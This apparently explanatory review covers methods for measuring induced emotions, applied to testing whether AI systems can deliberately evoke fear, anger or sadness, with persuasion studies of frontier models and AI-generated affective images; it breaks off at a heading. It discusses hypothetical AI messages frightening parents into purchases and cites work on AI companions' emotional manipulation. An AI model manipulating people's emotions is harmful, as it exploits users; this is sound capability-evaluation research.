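In 1996, Westermann and colleagues published the first systematic quantitative review of emotion induction procedures. They compared 11 procedures and found that film clips had the largest effects on both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The experiments they reviewed dated from 1975 to 1990, before researchers had developed most of today's standard film sets.

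The newer evidence for films comes from *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019), which combined 45 studies with 6,675 participants. Compared with neutral material, unpleasant films made people feel worse (*g* = 1.69) and pleasant films made them feel better (*g* = 1.22). These are very large effects for psychology. Arousal changed by similar amounts, 1.77 for unpleasant films and 1.34 for pleasant ones.

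The effects behind these averages varied a lot. For unpleasant films, about 96% of the spread in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. For pleasant films, there were signs of publication bias, so small studies with weak results may be missing. The main limitation for an AI test is that the analysis combines disgust, sadness, anger and fear into a single negative category, so the 1.69 doesn't measure how well films produce fear in particular.

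Studies that tried to produce more emotions also tended to have weaker effects for unpleasant films, by about a third of a standard deviation for each additional emotion. This could be chance, because the result was borderline and the researchers examined 15 features of the studies at once. If it is real, testing fear, outrage and guilt in one session could weaken the effects.

There is less evidence for recalled memories. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 797 people in total, all using the PANAS. Positive memories raised positive feeling by 0.70 and lowered negative feeling by 0.92. The second figure is partly due to three experiments that first made people feel bad, so they had more negative feeling to reduce. Only three inductions used negative memories.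 They raised negative feeling by 1.07 on average, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 to a rise of about 3, which is too wide to show whether negative memories make people feel worse.

Most of this work took place in laboratories, but people usually talk to AI systems alone at home. An earlier meta-analysis of internet studies found no good evidence that researchers can induce happiness online. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, had more success by combining several procedures. They randomly assigned 445 people to watch four minutes of a happy, sad or neutral video, followed by four minutes of matching music. The happy video was a comic song from *The Lion King*, and the sad one showed the death of the lion cub's father. During the music, some participants read Velten statements and others closed their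 eyes.

Compared with the neutral groups, the happy procedure raised joviality by 1.35 and the sad one raised sadness by 1.28. Adding the Velten statements to closed eyes had no further effect. The researchers also checked whether more people had dropped out of the sad groups, which would have left only the calmer participants to be counted. They found no significant difference, and 81% to 89% of each group remained.

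| Procedure | Outcome | Compared with | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant films | Less pleasant feeling | Neutral material | 1.69 |
| Pleasant films | More pleasant feeling | Neutral material | 1.22 |
| Negative memories | More negative feeling | Before the induction | 1.07 (very uncertain) |
| Positive memories | More positive feeling | Before the induction | 0.70 |
| Sad video and music online | More sadness | Neutral groups | 1.28 |
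| Happy video and music online | More joviality | Neutral groups | 1.35 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the comparisons differ. A large *g* also doesn't mean the emotion was strong. In the online experiment, average sadness among people who watched the sad video and then closed their eyes rose from 0.76 to 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "moderately" sad. The effect was large because most people started near the bottom of the scale and didn't differ much from each other. Viewers may well have felt angry too, since the lion dies because his brother betrays him, but the researchers asked only about sadness and joviality.

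### Neutral controls that aren't neutral

These comparisons all depend on the neutral condition, and it is hard to make people feel nothing in particular. Ribeiro and colleagues used a piece by the minimalist composer Steve Reich as their neutral music and asked 34 people to choose one of nine adjectives for how they felt. Eleven chose a neutral word (32%), twelve a positive one and eleven a negative one. Three of the nine adjectives were neutral, so random choices would have produced about the same share of neutral answers. The happy and sad pieces each evoked the intended emotion in more than 79% of listeners.

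The music had been chosen with care. In an earlier study, 24 of 27 people had rated the same piece at the exact midpoint of a scale from negative to positive, and Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues also used it as their neutral music. One possible explanation is that people can judge a piece to be neutral even when it makes them feel something. Another is that the list of adjectives gave participants no way to say they felt "slightly cheerful, but basically nothing".

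Neutral conditions can also calm people down. Fernández-Pérez and colleagues found that neutral memories and materials lowered negative feeling by 0.43 (their analysis reports decreases as positive numbers). Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues found that their online neutral groups became very slightly less sad, by 0.15. The neutral tasks may be soothing, or people may arrive a little nervous and settle down whatever the task.

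If a message from an AI system raises negative feeling by 0.3 and a neutral message lowers it by 0.4, the two groups differ by 0.7. That is the correct difference between the messages' effects, but it would be wrong to say that the AI raised negative feeling by 0.7, since most of the gap comes from readers of the neutral message feeling better. Reporting the change in each group avoids this confusion.

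Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues suspect that relaxing baselines such as nature documentaries make pleasant films look weaker than they are, because viewers already feel good. In their analysis, the effect of pleasant films seemed more than one standard deviation larger when the baseline combined a screensaver with ordinary film clips than when it was a documentary. Only four studies used the combined baseline, so the size of the gap is doubtful. Hewig and colleagues cut their neutral clips from feature films to reduce differences other than emotion between the neutral and emotional clips.

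### When participants give the expected answer

Demand characteristics, the cues to what the researcher expects, can be obvious in induction studies. A person who watches a lion cub nuzzle his dead father and is then asked "How sad are you?" knows what answer the researcher expects. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues began by instructing people to get into a happy, sad or neutral mood. Showing everyone every kind of clip causes a similar problem, because the contrast between clips reveals the study's purpose.

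Tests of how much reported emotion comes from demand have given mixed results, according to Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues, so researchers have no standard amount to subtract. In their own study, the inductions still had large effects after they adjusted for participants' tendency to give answers that make them look good. This is only partly reassuring, because wanting to look good is different from wanting to help the researcher, and someone willing to admit to her faults may still report the sadness that a study seems to call for. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues note that university students respond to demand more than other people do, which is a problem because so many studies in this field use students.

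One remedy is a cover story. Ribeiro and colleagues told participants that the study was about how the body responds to emotion and memory, but did not reveal its specific aims. Zhang and colleagues told participants they were comparing ways to change people's feelings, but gave identical instructions for the pleasant, unpleasant and neutral versions. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues told participants not to worry if they didn't feel the mood, and to answer honestly.

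Researchers can also use a suspicion probe, in which they ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. They usually start with an open question, so as not to suggest the answer, and then repeat the analysis without the people who guessed correctly. But someone who was frightened has good reason to guess that the study was about fear, so removing everyone who guessed correctly may remove the people in whom the induction worked best.

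A third approach is to have a separate group pretend, by reading a description of the procedure or going through a neutral version and then answering as they think a frightened person would. If their ratings match those of the real participants, the ratings alone can't show whether the real participants felt fear or were also pretending. Critics of this method, as Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues report, point out that people who can fake a mood on request may not do so when nobody has asked. A pretend group is more informative when the two groups differ. If real participants report some irritation along with their fear, and the pretenders, relying on common sense, report only fear, the real participants probably weren't just giving the expected answer.

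### How long induced feelings last

Emotions induced in the laboratory fade quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues, who measured the two-minute recovery after happy and sad music, also describe an earlier study in which people watched sad videos for ten minutes. The viewers' reported arousal dropped sharply after the first minute, although their skin conductance stayed above its resting level until the fourth. In another study, people watched emotional films for ten minutes and then shopped online. After about nine minutes of shopping, the films no longer affected their reported arousal.

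An induction can affect some feelings for longer than others. In an experiment reviewed by Fernández-Pérez and colleagues, 31 people thought of a sad memory while listening to slow music. By the end of the session, their sadness had returned to its starting level, but they were still less happy than before. A researcher who had asked only about sadness would have concluded that the induction had worn off.

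The effect of an induction can last longer if the induction continues. When researchers played happy or sad music throughout a 90-minute session, the effect weakened, but the two groups still differed at the end. A long chat that keeps returning to a frightening subject might similarly sustain fear.

A tester should therefore ask about feelings within a minute or so, and ask again later if duration matters. An emotion caused by an AI system may last longer than two minutes, or return, if the person believes its cause is real. A film viewer knows the story is fictional, but a mother who believes her baby monitor could catch fire has a reason to be afraid again every night.

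### Effects on judgement and behaviour

In 1968, Velten used other measures besides ratings. People who had read the cheerful sentences wrote faster and made more spontaneous remarks than the other groups, though a test with ambiguous images or similar material showed no difference. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues note that researchers have since found that induced moods affect thinking, judgement and behaviour as well as reported feelings.

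A 2011 meta-analysis by Lench and colleagues combined much of this evidence, covering happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety. According to Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues, the effects were stronger on people's reports of their feelings than on their thinking, behaviour or bodies. This is probably partly because demand inflates the reports and partly because many things besides feelings influence what someone does.

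Zhang and colleagues looked at the effect sizes in the same meta-analysis and pointed out that the four emotions felt different to participants but didn't produce consistent and specific differences in behaviour. If readers of an AI's message judge a product more harshly than a control group does, the message may have affected their emotions, but we can't tell from their judgement whether they were anxious or angry.

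The effect can also depend on the person. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that detected sadness indirectly, through memory and judgement tasks. Whether sad music affected the results depended on how much the music meant to the listener and how empathic they were. Similarly, a frightening story about baby monitors might sway only new parents' judgement, and an average over all readers would make the effect look small.

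## Building a test for an AI system

Psychologists can validate a film clip once and use it for years because it stays the same for every viewer, but an AI system writes something new for each reader, so researchers have to test the system itself. They must first decide what counts as evoking an emotion deliberately, reliably and in a targeted way.

In a test, a system evokes an emotion "deliberately" if its instructions control which emotion people feel, whether or not the system has intentions. If researchers pick a target emotion at random for each conversation, the target should predict which emotion rises in the reader. The same system should be able to raise fear in one conversation and anger in the next. A chatbot that unsettles everyone regardless of its instructions fails this test, because nobody can choose which emotion it evokes.

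"Targeted" refers to specificity, which is how far the target emotion rises above the others. "Reliably" means the effect holds across people, topics and repeated runs of the same instruction. A system that can evoke either fear or anger as instructed when it talks to students about burglary may fail with pensioners or on the subject of tax.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had unusually fine control over how hard one model, Llama-3.1-70B, tried to befriend the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour and added or subtracted it in graded amounts, from −1 to +1, instead of writing different instructions. A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that the friendly behaviour increased steadily with the setting while the text stayed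 coherent.

In the trials that followed, people liked moderately friendly versions best, so comparing only the two extremes would have missed the peak. Fear might also peak at a moderate strength, since a very lurid warning can strike readers as silly. A tester should therefore try several strengths of instruction. Kirk and colleagues also checked whether people simply rated friendlier versions higher on everything. On 100-point scales, the friendly versions scored 7.4 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging but only 0.2 points higher for being helpful, a difference well within the margin of error.

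### What to compare the AI with

The most important control is a neutral conversation with the same AI, of about the same length and on the same topic. Chatting with an AI can be fun, dull or irritating whatever its instructions, and comparing participants with a group that had no conversation wouldn't separate that effect from the effect of the instructions. The format alone can matter a lot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

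Akbulut and colleagues' control group turned over cards with written arguments, which also favoured one side, instead of having a neutral conversation. This was a sensible way to test whether the AI changed minds more than one-sided reading did, but it makes the results depend on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, worked unusually well, and the researchers think this may partly explain why the AI looked least effective on health.

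The topic needs to be the same for each target emotion because some topics are frightening in themselves. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), a study of how well chatbots comfort people, had 150 participants recall something that had made them angry and something that had made them afraid, in random order. The angry memories were about conflicts with friends or family, and the fearful ones were about work, money or health. That was fine for studying comfort, but if an AI system discussed family quarrels whenever its target was anger and illness whenever its target was fear, the topics alone might evoke the emotions. A tester can avoid this by assigning the topic and the target separately, so that the system has to discuss the same family quarrel to evoke fear in some conversations, anger in others and no particular emotion in the rest. Testing whether the system can choose a good topic for itself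 requires a separate condition.

A comparison with people shows whether the AI adds anything to what a human manipulator could already do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat had seven turns and 614 words from the AI. This comparison can help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't show that the AI argues better than a person would in a similar conversation.

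*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) came closer to a fair comparison. Participants chatted live with either a human listener or a chatbot, and the researchers matched the content of the chatbot's prompt to the listener's instructions. In a test of fear, the human should also have the same target, topic and time limit as the AI, and a reason to try hard, such as a bonus. Participants in both groups should believe the same thing about whether they are talking to a human or an AI, or the comparison will partly measure their opinion of AI.

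Borrowing the human result from another study is risky. A technical fault replaced one of Chen and colleagues' human videos, about the minimum wage, with a blank page, so they used the effect of a similar advert from an earlier experiment. That effect was 9.7 points, but it fell to 5.9 when they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The last comparison is a positive control, a condition already known to produce the emotion, such as a well-tested frightening film clip. If neither the AI nor the film frightens anyone, the questionnaire may be poor or the participants may not have been paying attention. If only the film frightens people, the result is stronger evidence that the AI can't. Psychologists often skip this kind of groundwork. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* describes a review of 348 experimental procedures from a leading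 social psychology journal, 48% of which had no support beyond seeming plausible.

Dropouts can distort these comparisons, as in any emotion induction. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion. A tester measuring fear can likewise assume that dropouts stayed at their starting level, but this treats someone who left because they were frightened as if their fear hadn't changed, so it's also worth reporting how many people left each group.

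### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers randomly assign people to a conversation in which an AI system tries to evoke fear, anger or sadness, to a neutral conversation with the same system, or to a frightening film clip. Afterwards everyone rates their own fear, anger and sadness from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of each rating is 25. The table shows how many points higher each group's average ratings are than the neutral group's.

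| Condition | Fear | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, target fear | **18** | 15 | 9 |
| AI, target anger | 13 | **20** | 8 |
| AI, target sadness | 7 | 6 | **16** |
| Frightening film clip | 24 | 6 | 5 |

When the AI's target was fear, fear rose by 18 points. Intensity is therefore *d* = 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72, where *d* is Hedges' *g* without the correction for sample size. That is a medium to large effect, and a company could truthfully advertise that its system evokes fear.

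But anger rose by 15 points in the same conversations. The two rises differ by only 3 points, or 0.12 standard deviations, so the system mostly upset people in general. The film raised fear by 24 points and anger by 6, a difference of 18. This shows that the questionnaire can separate the two emotions in these participants, so the scales alone don't explain the AI's poor specificity.

The weakness of reading across a row is that it compares answers to different questions. If people admit to anger more readily than to fear, the anger scores will be too high in every row. Reading down a column avoids this. Fear rose by 18 points when the target was fear and by 13 when it was anger, so targeting fear instead of anger added 5 points of fear. Anger likewise rose by 5 points more when it was the target than when fear was.

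These two results can be combined. With fear as the target, fear rose 3 points more than anger, and with anger as the target, it rose 7 points less. The instruction therefore moved the balance between the two emotions by 10 points:

(18 − 15) − (13 − 20) = 3 + 7 = 10

This is the best single measure of whether the operator can steer the system between fear and anger. If the second row had also been 18 and 15, the result would have been zero, even though the first row would be unchanged. The system in the example has some control over which of the two emotions it evokes, and it separates sadness from both more clearly.

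Averages can also hide differences between people. A 3-point gap could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly more fear than anger, or that half the readers were terrified and the other half furious. A hit rate would help distinguish these cases. A tester interested in trust can add a row and a column for it, although trust is an attitude and may take longer than one conversation to change.

### How many people a test needs

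Small studies often miss real effects. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a comparison of two groups with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the approximate number of people needed is:

*n* per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to reach significance, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, and doubling that gives 15.7. The doubling is needed because both groups contribute random error. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested rounding 15.7 to 16 so that people could remember it.

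A medium effect of *d* = 0.5 needs 63 people per group, and a small one of 0.2 needs 393. Halving the effect quadruples the number. For the invented example, the formula gives very different answers depending on the question:

| Question | Difference in points | *d* | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI raise fear? | 18 | 0.72 | 31 |
| Does fear rise more when the target is fear than when it is anger? | 5 | 0.20 | 393 |
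| When the target is fear, does fear rise more than anger? | 3 | 0.12 | 1,091 |
| Does the balance between fear and anger depend on the target? | 10 | 0.40 | 99 |

The last two rows assume that each person's fear rating minus their anger rating also has a standard deviation of 25, which is true if the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were 0.8, answering the third question would take only 437 people per group, because subtracting one rating from the other would remove much of the variation between people. If the ratings were uncorrelated, it would take 2,181. A pilot study can estimate the correlation.

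Testing specificity can take far more people than testing intensity, mainly because the difference between the rises in two emotions is usually smaller than either rise. Including a second target emotion helps a great deal, since fear should rise more than anger when fear is the target, and less when anger is. If the true difference is only 3 points, though, a tester may reasonably decide that the system isn't specific enough to matter and not pay for the larger test.

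A common shortcut is to test each emotion separately. With 20 people per group, the 18-point rise in fear would be significant and the 15-point rise in anger would not, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the AI evokes fear but not anger, even though the two rises are almost the same size. The research methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find differences between effects.

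Comparing a treatment's effects on different kinds of people also takes many participants. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Andrew Gelman considers a treatment with an effect of 25 points in one half of the population and 15 in the other. The average effect is 20 and the difference is 10. The estimate of the difference is half as large but has twice the standard error, so detecting the difference takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. If the effects were 30 and 10, it would take four times as many, and if they were 40 and 0, it would take the same number.

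Suppose an AI's warning had an effect of 25 on parents and 15 on other readers. A study with 80% power to show that the warning frightens people on average would have only 10% power to show that it frightens parents more. The few studies that found a significant difference would, on average, overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

### Topics and repeated runs

A study with thousands of participants can still test too few topics to estimate an AI's average effect precisely. Suppose an AI raises fear by 18 points on average, but the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10. The effect would be between −2 and 38 points on most topics, so on some the AI would hardly frighten anyone. If researchers test four topics, their estimate of the average has a standard error of at least 10 ÷ √4 = 5 points from the choice of topics alone. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce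 this error, but testing 25 topics lowers it to 2 points.

Chen and colleagues used two political issues and found that models ranked mostly the same on both, which is reassuring but is only weak evidence of how they would rank on a third. Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issues. They began with ten on which the public was fairly evenly divided, so that opinions could move in either direction, and then added 697 from polling topics and a list of policy areas. A test of fear needs similar care with subjects that already terrify people, because their fear has little room to rise.

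Repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a tester generates one frightening message and shows it to 500 people, she learns little about how frightening the system's other messages would be. She could instead generate 20 messages from the same prompt and show each to 25 people to see how consistently the system frightens readers. In live chats, every participant gets a different run, so the results cover many runs, but it is hard to separate variation in the AI from variation in the people.

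The analysis should account for variation between topics and messages as well as between people, or the results will look more certain than they are. It also helps to report how consistent the effect was across topics, because "Fear rose by more than ten points on 19 of 25 topics" describes reliability better than an average does.

### Weak prompts understate capability

An AI system may fail to frighten anyone in a test because the prompt was poorly written. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers try to draw out as much ability as a motivated bad actor could, by improving the prompt, training the model further or giving it more computing power. Otherwise a company may release a model that looks harmless and learn later that someone has found a better way to draw out its abilities.

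The persuasion experiments show how much prompting and extra training can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models to one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic prompt, so a more sophisticated prompt isn't necessarily more effective. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. Using it to choose among a small model's replies raised the effect from about 6 points to 9.

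A prompt that works for one model may also fail for another. Chen and colleagues gave four models the same fact-based prompt. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while the effect rose by less than 2 points for each of the other three. A tester who used only that prompt would have ranked GPT-4.1 last, even though it came second, behind Claude Sonnet 4, with a plain prompt.

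These studies measured opinions, and the best prompt for changing opinions may not be the best for evoking fear. A tester should try several prompts for each model, then measure the effect of the best one on new participants. If she tries eight prompts and just reports the best result, part of that result is luck. To avoid this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues used separate parts of their data to choose the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training and to measure its effect. They estimated the effect at 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

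Testers can always try another prompt, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody knows how much effort is enough. Testers should therefore report what they tried and for how long. They should also report how many requests the model refused. If a model refuses half the requests to frighten people, an average that includes the refusals fairly describes the model with its safeguards on, but understates what it could do without them.

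### When to ask about feelings

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the baby monitor message frightened readers and whether it made them buy a different monitor. She can ask about fear before or after they decide, but either order causes problems.

Asking readers about their emotions before they decide whether to buy may change their decision. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, describe an experiment in which sadness made people less satisfied with their lives. The effect disappeared when researchers first asked them about their feelings, perhaps because this reminded them where the sadness had come from. Rating an emotion can also strengthen it. For example, someone vaguely irritated may become angrier while filling in a hostility questionnaire. It is therefore hard to predict whether a question about fear would make readers more or less likely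 to buy.

Asking people to rate their emotions can change their bodily reactions. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, had people count backwards in steps of seven or thirteen while an experimenter criticised their performance. The experimenter acted annoyed and incompetent to cause anger, or warm to cause shame. Half the participants rated their emotions before and after the task, and the other half answered questions such as how often they used a webcam. In the anger condition, the amount of blood the heart pumped per minute rose about five times as much in people who answered the webcam questions as in those who rated their emotions. In the shame condition, rating emotions made no detectable difference. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

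If the tester waits until after the decision to ask about fear, the fear may have gone. Buying a new monitor could relieve it. People may also infer what they felt from what they did. A woman who has just spent $200 on a monitor might conclude that she must have been frightened. Studies that ask people to remember a moment in a chat have the same problem. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), for example, asked people to recall how they reacted to a chatbot's reply to a goodbye.

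One remedy is to vary the order at random, or to ask only half the participants about their feelings. With a fear message and a neutral message, this makes four groups:

| | Asked about feelings before deciding | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear message** | Decision | Decision |
| **Neutral message** | Decision | Decision |

If the message changes purchases by the same amount in both columns, the question probably did no harm. But comparing two effects requires the large samples Gelman describes, so a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence. Researchers rarely make this comparison. Of the 204 articles with manipulation checks that Hauser and colleagues reviewed, 180 used a verbal check that always came at the same point.

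Some researchers prefer to check the emotion in a separate pilot study. One group reads the message and immediately rates its feelings, while another group from the same population reads it and decides whether to buy, so neither measurement can affect the other. However, the tester learns only that the message raises both fear and purchases on average, not whether the frightened people were the ones who bought.

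In a chat, researchers can also search participants' replies for fearful or angry words without interrupting anyone. These words are only a rough guide to feelings, because people repeat words from the conversation and may type "that's scary" just to be polite. A heart monitor worn throughout the chat doesn't interrupt either, but the evidence on bodily signals suggests that it detects arousal better than fear.

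### Did the emotion cause the decision?

Even if the message increased both fear and purchases, the fear may not have caused the purchases. The message also contained a claim about batteries, and some readers may have believed it and replaced the monitor without feeling afraid.

Researchers often try to settle this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The simplest version multiplies the message's effect on fear by the difference in the chance of buying associated with each extra point of fear among people who read the same message. If the message raises fear by 18 points, and each extra point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of buying, the analysis would attribute 18 × 0.5 = 9 percentage points of the rise in purchases to fear.

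The weak part of this calculation is the 0.5. The researchers randomly assigned the message, but not how frightened each reader became. Cautious parents may be more easily frightened and more likely to replace anything that might be dangerous. Readers who trusted the AI may have felt more fear and bought more monitors because they believed the claim. If such differences account for half of the relationship, fear contributed 4.5 points, and if they account for all of it, fear contributed nothing.

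*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) states that the calculation assumes the level of fear is as good as random among people who received the same message and had the same measured characteristics beforehand. An experiment that randomises only the message cannot test this directly, so the paper recommends a sensitivity analysis. This shows how strong an unmeasured common cause of fear and the outcome would have to be to make the apparent role of fear disappear. If a weak one would be enough, the result deserves little confidence.

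Errors in measuring fear add to the problem. They often make fear look less important than it is, but when an analysis includes several related measures, such as fear, anger and belief in the claim, the errors can distort the results in any direction. Hauser and colleagues note that even moderately unreliable ratings can turn a negative relationship into a positive one.

Changing the fear separately gives better evidence. After everyone has read the same warning, researchers could randomly assign half of them to a short calming exercise before they decide whether to buy. If the exercise lowers fear and purchases but leaves belief in the battery fault unchanged, fear probably contributed to the purchases. But the exercise might also distract people or give them time to think. A second control group could spend the same few minutes on a dull task, to show how much of the change comes from the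 delay.

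## Pictures and texts made by AI

In the simplest experiments, an AI system makes pictures or texts in advance, and researchers show them to people and ask how they feel. Such a test can't show how well a system adapts to a particular person, but it lets many people rate the same item. Most of this work comes from psychologists who were short of suitable pictures for their own experiments and wanted to know whether AI-generated ones would do, not whether an AI could manipulate people.

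### Pictures that upset people

Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, needed negative and neutral pictures that each combined two of four categories: people, animals, trees and vehicles. Standard picture sets contain too few such pictures, so the researchers made their own with three AI image generators. The negative pictures showed scenes such as a fallen tree trapping an animal, and the neutral ones showed scenes such as a man asleep under a tree.

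In their first study, 65 people, nearly all students, rated 160 pictures that they had already seen during another task. In the second, 81 people who had never seen the pictures each rated 100 of them. Every picture appeared for two seconds. Participants then rated its valence from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive) and their own arousal from 1 to 9.

| Group | Valence, negative pictures | Valence, neutral pictures | Arousal, negative pictures | Arousal, neutral pictures |
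|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (65 people) | 2.54 | 5.81 | 5.14 | 3.78 |
| Study 2, first set (43 people) | 2.73 | 5.71 | 5.10 | 3.65 |
| Study 2, second set (38 people) | 2.65 | 5.68 | 5.24 | 3.16 |

The three groups agree closely. Chiu and colleagues report effect sizes (*d*) of 0.63 to 0.80, but these are probably a mistake, because they match the standard deviations of the ratings. In Study 1, the valence ratings differ by 3.27 points and the standard deviation is about 0.665, so *d* is about 4.9. Across the three groups, *d* calculated this way is 4.4 to 4.9 for valence and 2.1 to 2.6 for arousal. These corrected figures can't be compared with the 1.69 for unpleasant films, because the standard deviation here describes differences between pictures, not between people. Each picture's score is an average over dozens of raters, which removes most of the variation between people and makes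 *d* much larger.

The wording of the valence question is a bigger problem. Participants completed the sentence "This image is…", so someone could call a car crash very negative without feeling anything. The arousal question did ask about their own reaction, and the negative pictures averaged only just above the midpoint of its scale. The study also had no standard pictures for comparison. Chiu and colleagues compared their averages with published ratings by other people and found them similar.

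*Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* (Gilbert, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared existing pictures with AI-generated counterparts. The researchers took pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, mostly from a standard set, and used AI to make a counterpart of each from a description of its content. In the first round, 61 people saw 60 originals and 60 counterparts. In the second, 48 people saw 120 of each. The researchers didn't tell participants where the pictures came from. They collected ratings and measured pupil size, the late positive potential (a brain wave that is larger for emotional pictures) and alpha waves (which weaken more for emotional pictures).

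The effect sizes below (*r*, maximum 1) measure how clearly the responses followed the expected pattern, which is a steady change from pleasant to neutral to unpleasant pictures for valence, and a stronger response to pleasant and unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones for the other measures.

| Measure | Round 1, original | Round 1, AI | Round 2, original | Round 2, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence rating | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
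| Arousal rating | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Pupil size | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Late positive potential | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Alpha waves | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The AI pictures did about as well as the originals on ratings but worse on pupil size, where they had no detectable effect in the first round. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the black background in that round made pupils react strongly to light, and that the pictures were smaller and appeared for one second instead of two. But the originals affected pupils under the same conditions, so these differences can't be the whole explanation. The second round also used a newer image generator, which may have helped.

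People may have rated an AI picture of an injury as unpleasant because they recognised what it showed, while their bodies reacted less than they would to a photograph. The AI's neutral pictures may also not have been neutral. They produced a larger late positive potential than the original neutral pictures, which would shrink the difference between emotional and neutral pictures on that measure even if the emotional ones worked as intended.

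Neither study could show whether an AI had evoked the specific emotion it was meant to evoke. Gilbert and colleagues' unpleasant pictures mixed injuries, threatening animals and disgusting scenes, so an AI that disgusted people when it was meant to frighten them would have passed. *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (2026) reports six experiments in which people judged AI-edited images and related material only as positive or negative.

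### Pictures for a particular emotion

Behnke and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, made 847 images aimed at 12 separate emotions. In six studies, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated AI images and pictures from existing databases. *AI can generate images that are just as effective* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI images worked as well as traditional photographs. This is good evidence that AI can match the tools psychologists already have, but those tools aren't very specific. For example, the photographs of animals and weapons that Harmon-Jones and colleagues used to evoke fear also evoked a fair amount of anger. The university's page for the image library describes ratings on 18 scales, for both separate emotions and dimensions, so a tester can check what else each image evokes before using it.

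In *EmoGenie*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight image generators the same 400 prompts, each meant to evoke one of eight emotions, including fear, anger, disgust and sadness. Fifteen people looked at each image and chose the emotion it evoked in them. Success varied markedly between generators and between emotions.

The method can separate fear from anger, but it loses a lot of detail. Each image is assigned the emotion that gets the most votes. If six people choose fear, five disgust and four sadness, the image counts as frightening even though nine of the fifteen chose something else. Viewers also have to choose one of eight emotions, with no option for "nothing in particular", so a mildly uneasy viewer and a terrified one may both vote for fear.

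The 2025 preprint *Speaking in Feelings* reports a test of whether a language model could create texts and images that evoke chosen emotions by analogy, without naming them. The model used profiles of eighteen emotions, based on ratings that 547 people had given on several scales in an earlier study. Then 138 new people rated the texts and images on the same scales, and the researchers measured how closely these ratings matched the original profiles.

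They measured closeness by both the angle and the straight-line distance between the profiles. The angle compares the kind of emotion, while the distance also takes its strength into account. For example, suppose there are only two scales, the target profile is (6, 3), and readers average (4, 2). The angle is zero because both profiles have the same proportions, but the distance is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 because the feeling was weaker than intended.

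The model's material recreated fifteen of the eighteen emotions. It failed for disgust, satisfaction and gratitude, in both text and pictures. The failure for disgust is surprising because disgust is one of the easier emotions to induce with film. The fifteen successes are encouraging evidence that a model can target more than "good" or "bad" feelings. But a match with the target profile doesn't by itself show that a text evoked that specific emotion, because the text could also be close to another emotion with a similar profile. A stricter test is whether people's answers are closer to the target emotion than to any of the other seventeen.

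### Who chose the material

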